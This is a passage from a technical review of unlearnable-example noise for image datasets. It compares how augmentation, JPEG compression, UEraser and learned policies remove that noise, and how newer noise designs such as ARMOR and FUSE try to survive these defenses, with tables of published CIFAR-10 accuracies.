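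A likely reason is that the noise follows the same rule relating neighboring pixels across many images, even though the pixel values differ. No fixed weighting of the pixels can identify the class, but a convolutional network can detect the rule in small neighborhoods. If each pixel's change is a weighted sum of its neighbors' changes, the rule still holds after mixup scales every change by $\lambda$. CutMix moves a patch of the pattern but preserves the rule within it. If this explanation is right, mixing fails whenever the network can still recognize the noise after scaling or cutting, whether or not a linear classifier could.

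Zhu and colleagues argue that linear shortcuts are an incomplete explanation in general. Across the kinds of noise they tested, the loss in accuracy had almost no correlation (0.03) with how well a linear network could fit the noise. They propose that the noise works by reducing mutual information, a measure of how much a network's features for the perturbed images reveal about its features for the clean ones. This reduction correlated much more strongly with lost accuracy (0.78), but it mostly describes the damage and doesn't explain why mixing fails to repair it.

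Liu and colleagues instead suggest that the noise makes a deep network behave more like a linear one. As indirect evidence, they report that networks became more vulnerable to a simple attack on test images that exploits linear behavior when half the training data carried noise. Mixup also encourages linear behavior, so if they are right, mixup may reinforce the effect.

### What the tests found

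Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with every training image perturbed within a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean test images for four of the eight kinds of noise they tested with augmentation.

| Noise | Flips and crops | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Error-minimizing | 24.2% | 22.9% | 24.1% | 27.2% |
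| Robust error-minimizing | 22.9% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 18.7% |
| Neural-tangent | 23.1% | 17.7% | 25.5% | 19.0% |
| Autoregressive | 17.4% | 12.8% | 16.2% | 16.2% |

The highest accuracy in any of the 24 combinations of noise and augmentation was 27.2%. Augmentation lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) apparently reached the opposite conclusion in *ARMOR*. They used DeepAA, which learns an augmentation policy layer by layer, choosing operations in each layer so that the augmented images produce gradients similar to those from the original images. Against error-minimizing noise, DeepAA raised accuracy from 21.4% to 66.1% on a wide 34-layer ResNet and from 25.1% to 56.1% on a ResNet-18.

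The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of augmentation. The next table compares four studies of error-minimizing noise that all use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Augmentation | Huang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.9% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 24.2% |
| Cutout | 19.3% | | 23.5% | 22.9% |
| CutMix | 22.4% | | 29.4% | 24.1% |
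| Mixup | 58.5% | 33.7% | 48.3% | 27.2% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.7% | 44.0% | | |
| DeepAA | | 56.1% | | |
| Shuffled color channels | | | 57.6% | |
| Grayscale | | | 89.2% | |

Gong and colleagues describe their baseline as having no augmentation, but it probably included flips and crops. Their ResNet-18 reached 94.1% on clean data, whereas Liu and colleagues got 91.5% with flips and crops and 83.9% without them.

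The studies agree that cutout, CutMix and Fast AutoAugment do almost nothing. Fast AutoAugment is an automatically chosen mix of rotation, cutout and changes to contrast, brightness and sharpness.

Studies disagree widely about mixup, and no one has explained why. Accuracy was highest in the study with the shortest training and lowest in the one with the longest. Huang's group trained for 60 epochs, Gong's and Liu's groups for 100, and Zhu's group for 200. The network may learn something from the pictures early on and come to rely on the noise later. But the starting learning rate also rose from 0.025 to 0.5 across these studies, and differences in the noise or the blending weights could matter too. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to measure how unlearnable data are. In their own tests, accuracy with mixup was 48.3% against one kind of noise, but 26.4% or lower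 against the seven other kinds that had worked when training used flips and crops.

### Why a learned policy does better

DeepAA chooses from 18 operations, none of which mixes images. They include rotation, shearing, cutout and many changes to color and brightness. Unlike mixing, these operations can alter the noise without a matching change to the label. For example, solarizing inverts the pixels beyond a brightness threshold, which reverses the sign of the noise there. Posterizing at its strongest setting leaves 16 brightness levels, each 16 steps wide, so by a simple calculation a change of 8 steps disappears about half the time.

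The color operations may matter most. In tests by Liu and colleagues, rotation and perspective changes left accuracy below 30%, while shuffling the color channels raised it to 57.6% and converting the images to grayscale raised it to 89.2%, about the same as grayscale training on clean data. DeepAA can also remove most of an image's color, but its results combine all the operations, so they don't isolate how much of the gain came from color.

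No single operation works against every kind of noise. Grayscale left accuracy at 19.4% against targeted adversarial noise and 38.4% against autoregressive noise. On a ResNet-18, DeepAA reached 90.7% against neural-tangent noise but only 40.2% against targeted adversarial noise. It did better than mixing against class-wise error-minimizing noise, raising accuracy from 12.2% to 41.5%. Most of these results are far below the 94.5% that DeepAA reached on clean data. Image compression and loss-maximizing augmentation generally recover more accuracy.

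Huang and colleagues tested cutout, mixup, CutMix and Fast AutoAugment in the 2021 paper that introduced unlearnable examples. Their 58.5% with mixup is slightly higher than the 56.1% that Gong and colleagues reported for DeepAA in 2025 on the same type of network. Gong and colleagues were therefore not the first to show that augmentation threatens this kind of protection, although they write that, to their knowledge, they were. Huang and colleagues took their own results as a sign that the noise was "fairly robust", so the 2025 paper differs partly in emphasis. It also adds DeepAA and tests many more networks and datasets.

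Some of those additional results need checking. For mixup against error-minimizing noise on a set of face photographs, *ARMOR* lists an accuracy of 47.96% in one table and 7.96% in another, and three other augmentations show similar discrepancies. The CIFAR-10 figures are the same in both tables.

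## Why do compression and loss-maximizing augmentation work where mixing fails?

Compression and loss-maximizing augmentation can destroy the noise in an unlearnable image without changing the label, whereas mixing blends noise and label in the same proportions. In a 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, strong compression restored accuracy to 81–83% on every kind of noise tested but lowered accuracy on clean data from 94.5% to 82.7%. UEraser, which trains on whichever of several heavily altered copies of each image has the highest loss, kept accuracy on clean data at 93.3%. It restored accuracy to more than 90% against some kinds of noise but only to 67–71% against the most resistant.

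### Coarse noise and fine noise

How the noise looks depends on how long the data owner trained the surrogate. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) compared 12 ways of making the noise. A barely trained surrogate produces large, smooth patches that differ strongly between the red, green and blue channels, while a fully trained one produces fine, grainy patterns.

Their explanation is that networks learn coarse patterns before fine ones, so a barely trained surrogate responds mostly to coarse patterns and the optimized noise is coarse too. To check this, they computed noise on a surrogate at several points between its first and sixtieth epoch. The noise became finer as training progressed, whether they minimized or maximized the loss.

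Grayscale conversion removes much of the coarse, colored noise. It replaces the three color channels with one weighted sum, usually 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. If the noise adds 8 brightness steps to red and blue and subtracts 8 from green, the gray value changes by only $8\times(0.299-0.587+0.114)\approx-1.4$ steps. Grayscale conversion would not weaken noise that shifts all three channels equally.

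Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues also copied a single channel into the other two, which leaves that channel's noise untouched. Against error-minimizing noise, this still restored accuracy to 86.6–87.9%, compared with 93.0% for grayscale. The shortcut therefore seems to lie mostly in differences between channels.

JPEG compression works better on fine patterns. It splits the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to very fine. It then rounds the coefficient $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $Q$:

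$$\hat{c}=Q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/Q).$$

The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, and they grow as the quality setting falls. At quality 10, the standard step for the finest patterns is 255, so JPEG sets any coefficient below about 127 to zero. Noise of up to 8/255 can change a coefficient by at most 64, so it rarely leaves a trace in those patterns. At quality 90 the step is about 20, and much of the noise can survive. (These figures follow from the JPEG format and do not come from the paper.)

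Reducing the bit depth is cruder and works like posterizing. With two bits per channel, only four brightness levels remain, so a change of 8 steps on the original scale disappears about seven times out of eight.

### Compression against 12 kinds of noise

Besides the kinds already described, Liu and colleagues tested Deep Confuse and ShortcutGen, which train a network to generate the noise, and TensorClog, which is designed to make the surrogate's gradients vanish. Hypocritical noise lowers the loss of a fully trained surrogate, and self-ensemble noise is made using several saved stages of one surrogate's training. The synthetic patches are random patterns for each class and need no surrogate. Liu and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image, compressed the training images but not the test images, and trained a ResNet-18 for 60 epochs. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

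| Noise | Surrogate | No compression | Two-bit color | Grayscale | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.7% | 88.7% | 92.4% | 85.4% |
| Deep Confuse | Barely trained | 16.3% | 61.1% | 93.1% | 81.8% |
| Neural-tangent | Barely trained | 42.5% | 62.5% | 74.3% | 69.5% |
| Error-minimizing | Barely trained | 21.1% | 36.5% | 93.0% | 81.5% |
| Robust error-minimizing | Barely trained | 25.4% | 40.8% | 92.8% | 82.3% |
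| ShortcutGen | Barely trained | 33.1% | 70.1% | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| TensorClog | Fully trained | 88.7% | 84.9% | 79.8% | 85.3% |
| Hypocritical | Fully trained | 71.5% | 83.5% | 61.9% | 85.5% |
| Targeted adversarial | Fully trained | 8.2% | 46.0% | 9.1% | 83.9% |
| Self-ensemble | Fully trained | 3.9% | 47.4% | 3.6% | 84.4% |
| Synthetic patches | None | 19.1% | 66.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| Autoregressive | None | 13.3% | 31.5% | 34.0% | 85.2% |
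| One-pixel | None | 36.6% | 53.8% | 42.4% | 82.5% |

Grayscale did best against every noise from a barely trained surrogate, and JPEG did best of the three against every noise from a fully trained one. Grayscale did nothing against targeted adversarial or self-ensemble noise. JPEG also worked against most of the coarse noise, probably because it stores color less precisely than brightness, so it is the safer choice for a trainer who doesn't know which noise the data contain.

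The paper's headline average of 81.7% matches the JPEG results if TensorClog is excluded, a reasonable exclusion because TensorClog hardly lowered accuracy. Choosing the best of the three compressions for each noise would raise that average to 85.8%. Grayscale and JPEG together gave at least 79% accuracy against every noise except neural-tangent noise, where accuracy was 69.9%.

To confirm that compression removes the shortcut, Liu and colleagues added the noise to test images as well. Networks trained on perturbed images classified at least 93.8% of these correctly. Compressing the test images reduced accuracy to between 10% and 25%, so the networks had been relying on the noise and could no longer use it.

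The same study supports the prediction that CutMix weakens one-pixel noise. CutMix raised accuracy from 36.6% to 76.4% and cutout raised it to 67.9%, while mixup reached only 45.1%. CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. Mixing can therefore defeat an unlearnable dataset when the noise is as localized as a small backdoor patch.

Adversarial training, which trains on images altered to raise the network's loss, restored about as much accuracy as JPEG compression against most of the noise. But it took seven times as long and reached only 14.4% accuracy against one-pixel noise, because it prepares the network for small changes to many pixels.

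Compression did worse on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, JPEG lowered accuracy on clean data from 77.4% to 57.8%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by only about four points, but accuracy reached 18.2% against robust error-minimizing noise and 30.8% against synthetic patches, compared with 62.0% for ordinary training on clean images. A likely reason is that each 8×8 JPEG block covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR image but a tiny part of a larger photograph. Noise that varies slowly across the photograph is nearly uniform within each block, and JPEG preserves smooth patterns best.

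### UEraser

UEraser doesn't need to know whether the noise is coarse or fine. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, train as follows:

1. Make five random copies of each image. The operations are a cloud-like change in brightness and contrast, a random reordering of the color channels, and TrivialAugment, which applies ordinary changes such as rotations at random strength.
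2. Compute the network's loss on each copy and keep the copy with the highest loss.
3. Update the network on the copies kept.
4. After 50 epochs, make only one copy of each image, and continue to epoch 200.

For the first 50 epochs this is the MaxUp rule with stronger operations.

A high loss suggests an operation has broken the shortcut. A network that has begun to rely on the noise easily predicts the label from any copy where the noise is intact, so the loss on that copy is low. If an operation destroys the noise, the network has to use the picture, which it hasn't learned to do, and the loss rises. Training on that copy encourages the network to learn from the picture. Making several copies raises the chance that at least one breaks the shortcut.

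The loss is an imperfect signal because it also rises when an operation ruins the picture, so the operations have to leave the object recognizable. Using five copies matters most early in training, before the network has learned a shortcut. Accuracy against error-minimizing noise reached about 80% after the first 50 epochs, and single-copy training, which takes less compute, then raised it above 93%.

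Qin and colleagues tested UEraser on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. They also ran UEraser-Lite, which uses the same operations but makes only one copy throughout.

| Noise | Ordinary training | UEraser-Lite | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 21.2% | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 33.1% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| Hypocritical | 72.1% | 85.7% | 87.6% |
| Synthetic patches | 15.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
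| Autoregressive | 12.0% | 92.1% | 93.2% |

Most of the recovery came from the operations themselves, since choosing the copy with the highest loss added 0.2 to 5.5 points. The choice mattered more when it continued throughout training. Against synthetic patches, making five copies in all 200 epochs raised accuracy from 85.1% to 91.8%, and extending training to 300 epochs raised it to 95.0%.

No single operation was enough against error-minimizing noise. Brightness changes alone gave 29.5% accuracy, and TrivialAugment alone gave 48.8%. Adding color-channel reordering to TrivialAugment raised accuracy to 69.2%, and using all three operations raised it to 90.8%. Combining operations seems to help because noise that still works after a rotation may not work after a change of color.

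UEraser's main drawback is its longer training time. Qin and colleagues report that ordinary CIFAR-10 training converges in about 60 epochs, but UEraser-Lite needs more than 150. By the same rough estimate as for MaxUp, an epoch with five copies takes about 2.3 times as long as an ordinary one. The full 200 epochs would then take about four and a half times as long as 60 ordinary epochs.

### Accuracy on clean and protected data

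Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on more recent types of noise. Transferable noise is meant to work across training methods and datasets, and game-theoretic noise is designed by treating the owner and trainer as opponents in a game. Stable error-minimizing noise, like the robust version, is meant to withstand adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues' own mutual-information noise makes the network's features for images of the same class as similar as possible. For comparison, the table includes purification, in which a diffusion model (a type of image generator) adds random noise to each training image and then removes it.

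| Noise | No defense | Compression | UEraser | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 82.7% | 93.3% | 89.2% |
| Error-minimizing | 24.2% | 82.8% | 91.4% | 86.6% |
| Neural-tangent | 23.1% | 80.8% | 93.4% | 85.1% |
| Autoregressive | 17.4% | 82.8% | 93.3% | 88.4% |
| Transferable | 11.3% | 82.6% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| Game-theoretic | 12.0% | 83.1% | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 22.9% | 82.6% | 69.6% | 86.3% |
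| Stable error-minimizing | 14.8% | 81.9% | 70.5% | 87.3% |
| Mutual-information | 10.0% | 81.4% | 67.1% | 86.2% |

With compression, accuracy on protected data was within two points of accuracy on clean data. Compression had evidently removed nearly all of the noise's effect, and the remaining loss came from damage to the images. UEraser does little damage to clean images, but some of the more resistant noise still works against it. Compression is therefore the riskier choice for a trainer who suspects, but isn't sure, that the data is protected.

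Gentler compression reduces that loss. Zhu and colleagues also varied the JPEG quality:

| Noise | Quality 6 | Quality 10 | Quality 15 | Quality 20 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 83.1% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 88.2% |
| Error-minimizing | 77.6% | 82.9% | 84.9% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 78.0% | 82.2% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| Neural-tangent | 76.4% | 79.4% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 81.5% |
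| Autoregressive | 78.9% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 86.7% | 88.4% |
| Mutual-information | 77.6% | 81.9% | 84.6% | 85.3% | 85.0% |

These results favor quality 20 or 30 over the usual 10, but the 2023 tests of Image Shortcut Squeezing favor 10. In those tests, raising the quality from 10 to 30 lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 70.5% against error-minimizing noise and from 78.7% to 42.1% against synthetic patches. At quality 90, accuracy against error-minimizing noise was 22.0%, almost the same as without compression. Neither paper explains the difference, so quality 10 is the cautious choice for a trainer who can't check the result on clean images. In their 2026 study of linear shortcuts, Liu and colleagues also varied the quality and found that noise built to be linearly separable resisted JPEG best. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports an average improvement of 38% from JPEG across four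 kinds of noise, including its own.

Reported results for UEraser vary more. Against robust error-minimizing noise, its inventors measured 91.0% and Zhu and colleagues measured 69.6%. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2024), an earlier comparison, reported 78.4%. In that comparison, UEraser reached only 47.5% against error-maximizing noise, which raises a trained network's loss on each image, while compression reached 84.4%. The fine grain of that noise can't fully explain the gap, because autoregressive noise is also fine-grained and UEraser reached 87.2% against it in the same test.

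*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* also proposes a defense that combines strong cropping, color changes and random grayscale with adversarial noise, which are small changes that make the images hard for a simple two-layer network to classify. Against error-minimizing noise, accuracy was 75.6% with the augmentation alone, 10.7% with the adversarial noise alone, and 88.0% with both. Against error-maximizing noise, the combination reached only 61.2%.

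Some newer noise resists both JPEG and UEraser. *DiffUE* (2026) reports that its noise kept CIFAR-10 accuracy to 17.2% against JPEG compression and 14.2% against UEraser.

### Searching for transformations

Different transformations remove different noise, so a trainer might search for the best ones. In *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets*, Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024) do this by trial and error. They apply one transformation to every image, add the altered copies to the training set, and train a network. They keep the copies if accuracy on clean test images rises, and repeat this with other transformations until accuracy reaches a target. The transformations include shrinking or expanding bright areas, blurring, and copying one color channel into the others.

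Accuracy rose to between 85.3% and 90.8% on all 13 kinds of noise tested. Every successful recipe changed the color channels, which fits the results with grayscale and UEraser. The method takes a lot of compute, because the training set can grow to six times its original size and every transformation tried requires another training run.

Hapuarachchi and colleagues' results probably overstate what the transformations do. They chose the transformations by accuracy on the clean test images, then reported accuracy on the same images. They also started their CIFAR-10 experiments from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and pretraining alone weakens the protection. Against self-ensemble noise, the pretrained network reached 83.8% without any transformations and 88.3% with them. Qin and colleagues saw a similar effect when a pretrained ResNet-18, fine-tuned on error-minimizing noise, reached about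 66% accuracy without a defense. The transformations mattered much more in other cases, such as against error-minimizing noise, where they raised Hapuarachchi and colleagues' accuracy from 28.6% to 85.3%.

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, replace trial and error with a gradient search, which they call GAA. They first train a surrogate on the protected data until it relies on the shortcut, then freeze it. The search looks for the augmentation policy $\pi$ that maximizes

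$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(T_\pi(x)),y\big)-0.1\,\|\phi(T_\pi(x))-\phi(x)\|_2^2-0.1\,\|T_\pi(x)-x\|_2^2.$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate, $T_\pi$ applies the policy, and $\phi$ extracts features with a public network. The first term rewards breaking the shortcut, and the two penalties discourage changes that would ruin the picture. During the search, each stage of the policy outputs a weighted average of the results of all its candidate operations, so the trainer can adjust the weights by gradient steps. There are up to 18 candidates, including rotation, color changes and blur. The target network then trains with the resulting policy on UEraser's schedule.

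Dang and colleagues tuned an augmentation policy to error-minimizing noise and compared it with random choices from the same operations and with UEraser's fixed policy. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Noise in the training data | GAA, tuned to error-minimizing noise | Random choice | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Error-minimizing | 80.0% | 77.3% | 83.9% |
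| Self-ensemble | 78.1% | 70.8% | 89.7% |
| Deep Confuse | 70.3% | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| Neural-tangent | 55.0% | 80.3% | 90.2% |
| Autoregressive | 22.1% | 48.0% | 89.4% |

The table leaves out targeted adversarial noise because its published results for GAA and random choice are identical to those for error-minimizing noise, which looks like a copying error. UEraser beat GAA on every kind of noise, and random choice beat UEraser only on Deep Confuse, by less than a point.

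GAA's policy had specialized because the search favored operations that disrupted the predictions of a surrogate that had learned one kind of shortcut, and those operations did much less against other shortcuts. When Dang and colleagues tuned a new policy to neural-tangent noise, accuracy against that noise rose from 55.0% to 85.9%, compared with 80.3% for random choice and 90.2% for UEraser. Trainers could tune the policy to their own dataset, since they have the protected images. But images scraped from the web may come from many owners who used different tools, and a policy tuned to the most common noise could fail against the rest.

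Even against the right noise, tuning helped only a little. GAA's 2.7-point lead over random choice on error-minimizing noise disappeared on a ResNet-50, where the results were 83.1% and 83.2%. Using the surrogate's loss to decide which operations to include also worked poorly. For error-minimizing noise, it led Dang and colleagues to exclude grayscale, which on its own had restored 93.0% accuracy in the 2023 tests, although the remaining operations could still alter an image's colors. Dang and colleagues suspect that GAA falls short of UEraser because its search approximates gradients through operations that have none, and the approximation errors add up.

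### JPEG against poisons aimed at image generators

JPEG compression also weakens poisons that people add to their pictures to prevent an image generator from imitating them. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies textual inversion, which teaches a generator a new object from a few photographs. Training leaves the generator fixed and adjusts only the representation of one new word that the user can put in a prompt. The poisons either disrupt the generator's denoising or make its encoder represent the photograph as something unrelated.

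JPEG compression changes the distribution of the pixel changes in these poisons. Before compression, the changes cluster near the largest positive and negative values allowed, because the attacker perturbs the image as much as possible. After compression at quality 25, the remaining differences from the clean image follow a bell curve around zero, like ordinary random error.

Styborski and colleagues tested six poisons with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how closely the generated objects resembled the clean photographs. Average similarity was 0.46 with clean training images and 0.21 with poisoned ones. JPEG compression raised it to 0.37, closing about two thirds of the gap, and improved the result for every poison. Two methods that clean the images with a diffusion model reached only 0.19 and 0.24. With clean training images, JPEG lowered similarity only from 0.46 to 0.45. It did much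 more harm in the CIFAR-10 tests, probably because those images are smaller and were compressed more heavily.

Styborski and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with two other changes to training. The poisons have most of their effect when the generator trains on pictures with little added noise, so they trained only on noisier ones. They also ignored the loss outside the object's outline. With JPEG and both changes, average similarity on poisoned images was 0.46, the same as ordinary training on clean images.

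None of these six poisons appears to have been designed to withstand compression. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes a poison designed to do so, which uses a differentiable version of JPEG to move the perturbation into the coarser patterns that compression preserves.

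## Can unlearnable examples be built to survive augmentation?

Data owners can make noise that survives mixup and CutMix, and some designs also survive grayscale conversion, learned augmentation or mild compression. Strong compression is harder to survive. In CIFAR-10 tests of four of the five designs below, JPEG compression at quality 10 restored accuracy to between 55% and 82%. The owner also has to choose the noise before the trainer chooses a defense, and trainers increasingly start from pretrained networks, which make the noise even less effective.

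### Simulating the trainer's defense

Error-minimizing noise keeps the training loss low, so a transformation that raises the loss again gives the network a reason to learn from the picture. An owner can prepare for this by simulating the transformation while making the noise. Robust error-minimizing noise, from 2022, did so for adversarial training. In the form that Gong and colleagues give, the owner solves

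$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\rho}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta+\rho),\,y\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the change an adversarial trainer would add to the image. The noise $\delta$ has to keep the loss low even after the worst such change. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, note that the method also averages over random transformations to counter augmentation.

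This preparation covers only small changes. Zhu and colleagues tested the noise on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 30.6% when the trainer used adversarial changes of 2/255 and 39.5% at 4/255, but 81.9% at 6/255. In their 2026 study of linear shortcuts, Liu and colleagues found that even light JPEG compression, at quality 90, restored accuracy to 67.2%. They also measured that the noise takes about 15 GPU-hours to make, compared with less than half an hour for ordinary error-minimizing noise.

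ARMOR, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2025, simulates augmentation instead. Its owner doesn't know which network or augmentation the trainer will use, so the method guesses a sensible augmentation for each class:

1. Take two batches of noisy images from the class. Compute the training gradient on one batch as it is.
2. Apply each of 18 candidate operations to the other batch, and keep the operation whose gradient points most nearly in the same direction.
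3. Train the surrogate for ten batches on images augmented this way.
4. Adjust the noise in ten small steps to lower the surrogate's loss on the augmented images, then repeat from step 1.

The reasoning behind step 2 is that good augmentation produces images that still look like the original data, so the two gradients should agree. The surrogate is a ResNet-18 with an extra module that lets each position in the image use information from every other position, because networks trained with augmentation use more of the picture. ARMOR also uses a smaller step size when the gradients have been large.

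On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on ARMOR's images reached 21.2% accuracy with mixup and 28.8% with DeepAA, the learned augmentation policy. With PuzzleMix, a version of mixup designed to keep the most informative parts of both images, it reached 17.9%. For robust error-minimizing noise, the corresponding accuracies were 31.6%, 43.3% and 40.4%, respectively.

About half of ARMOR's improvement against DeepAA comes from its adjustable step size, which has nothing to do with augmentation. Accuracy was 56.1% with ordinary error-minimizing noise and 42.2% once the owner simulated augmentation. The extra module lowered it by only 0.3 points, and the adjustable step size lowered it by another 13. An adjustable step size might have improved ordinary error-minimizing noise too, but Gong and colleagues don't report trying this.

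ARMOR's results on faces are weaker than they first appear. The main comparison lists 23.1% accuracy with DeepAA and a budget of 8/255 for every method, but the breakdown by budget lists 23.1% at 16/255 and 70.7% at 8/255. ARMOR apparently had twice the budget of the methods it beat. At the same budget, it would have lost to both ordinary and robust error-minimizing noise, which kept accuracy to 42.6% and 36.9%. This matters more than a small difference on CIFAR-10 because photographs of faces are the standard example of data that people want to protect.

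Gong and colleagues tested ARMOR against feature distillation, a modified form of JPEG compression, and accuracy stayed at 16.1%. However, feature distillation raised accuracy on ordinary error-minimizing noise only to 31.2%, while JPEG at quality 10 restores it to more than 80%. The test is therefore little evidence of how ARMOR would do against strong compression.

### Building a stronger shortcut

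Zhu and colleagues don't simulate any augmentation. Their mutual-information noise tries to make the shortcut so strong that ordinary changes can't break it. For an image $j$ with features $g_j$, the main part of the loss is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\ne y_j} e^{\,g_j\cdot g_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j} e^{\,g_j\cdot g_k/\tau}}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low when the image's features resemble those of its own class and differ from those of other classes. The owner alternates between lowering this loss by changing the noise and training the surrogate normally on the noisy images.

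The theory behind the method is an upper bound on how much information the features of noisy images can contain about the features of clean ones. If each class's features roughly follow a bell curve, the bound falls as the features within a class become less spread out. Zhu and colleagues treat one term in the bound as constant, although changing the noise would normally change it, so the theory is better read as motivation than as proof that the method works.

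In practice the noise is very effective against mixing. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 10.1% and 10.8% with cutout, CutMix and mixup. With ordinary training, a noise budget of only 4/255 held accuracy to 10.5%. The noise also resisted adversarial training at 6/255 much better than the other nine kinds in that test, with accuracy of 45.6% compared with at least 76.8% for the others.

Perturbation-induced linearization, from Liu and colleagues, uses the simplest possible surrogate, a linear classifier $f$ trained on the clean images. The owner publishes $x-\delta$ and chooses $\delta$ to minimize

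$$0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\,y\big)+0.1\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big).$$

The first term makes the noise alone predict the label. The second makes the published image look equally likely to belong to any class. Because $f$ is linear, $f(x-\delta)=f(x)-f(\delta)$, so subtracting the noise cancels the evidence the classifier found in the image. This leaves a consistent pattern, $-\delta$, that a new network can easily connect with the label.

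Making this noise for all of CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds. Accuracy was 10.8% with CutMix and 11.1% with mixup. It was only 17.0% with grayscale, which restores accuracy to about 89% on ordinary error-minimizing noise. JPEG compression was a better defense, with accuracy of 35.3% at quality 90, 58.4% at quality 30 and 76.7% at quality 10.

### Spreading the noise over all frequencies

Compression removes some of an image's frequencies and keeps others, so an owner might put a working shortcut in every frequency range. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to generate noise that does this. At each step, it splits the noisy image into frequencies, from coarse patterns to fine ones, deletes a random range of them, and trains the generator to keep the classification loss low on what is left. The generator can't rely on any one range because it may be deleted.

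A further term rewards noise whose energy is evenly spread. If $P(u,v)$ is the share of the noise's energy at frequency $(u,v)$, the generator tries to increase the entropy

$$H(\delta)=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log P(u,v).$$

The last part of the method trains the coarse half of the image to produce the same predictions as the fine half, which can mislead a network more easily.

Deleting random frequencies contributes most to FUSE's resistance to a filter that removes fine detail. A ResNet-18 trained on filtered CIFAR-10 images protected by FUSE reached 10.1% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 57.4% when FUSE omitted the random deletion, but only to 15.1% when it omitted the entropy term and 17.0% when it omitted the link between coarse and fine patterns.

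### Which defenses each design has faced

The table compares the five designs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. Each newer design's figures come from its own paper. The figures for robust error-minimizing noise come from Zhu and colleagues, except those for DeepAA, which come from Gong and colleagues, and grayscale, which come from Liu and colleagues. Blank cells mark combinations without a comparable figure.

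| Defense | Robust error-minimizing | ARMOR | Mutual-information | Linearization | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.9% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 9.4% |
| Mixup | 18.7% | 21.2% | 10.8% | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| CutMix | 24.4% | | 10.2% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| DeepAA | 43.3% | 28.8% | | | |
| Grayscale | 69.4% | | | 17.0% | |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 85.2% | | 85.0% | 58.4% | 31.6% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 82.2% | | 81.9% | 76.7% | 54.6% |
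| UEraser | 69.6% | | 67.1% | | |
| Diffusion purification | 86.3% | | 86.2% | | |
| Autoencoder purification | 86.4% | | 84.9% | | 12.2% |
| Adversarial training | 86.0% | | 70.6% | 79.3% | 10.8% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that JPEG or diffusion purification restores accuracy to more than 80% on every noise they tested, including their own. Cai and colleagues describe FUSE as keeping accuracy near random guessing under the defenses they tried, including JPEG. These results conflict less than they seem to, because neither group tested the other's noise, and Cai and colleagues report no results for UEraser, diffusion purification or grayscale on its own. They tested FUSE against grayscale only as a random part of a defense that also used strong cropping, color changes and adversarial noise, and accuracy under that defense was 25.1%.

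FUSE's JPEG results on CIFAR-10 don't fit the description "near random-guess" either. Accuracy was 11.0% at quality 90, but 35.2% at quality 20 and 54.6% at quality 10. Another recent method, with a certified limit on the accuracy a trainer can reach, did almost as well at quality 10, with 54.8%. FUSE worked better on 100 classes of ImageNet, where accuracy didn't exceed 9.5% at any quality, compared with at least 54.6% on clean images.

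Cai and colleagues also combined JPEG with the filter that removes fine detail, which makes their results hard to compare with others. On transferable noise, an older kind, accuracy at quality 10 was 59.5% in their test but 83.2% in Zhu and colleagues' test with JPEG alone. The filter may have removed detail the network needed. If so, JPEG alone could raise accuracy on FUSE above 54.6%, and a trainer would have no reason to add the filter.

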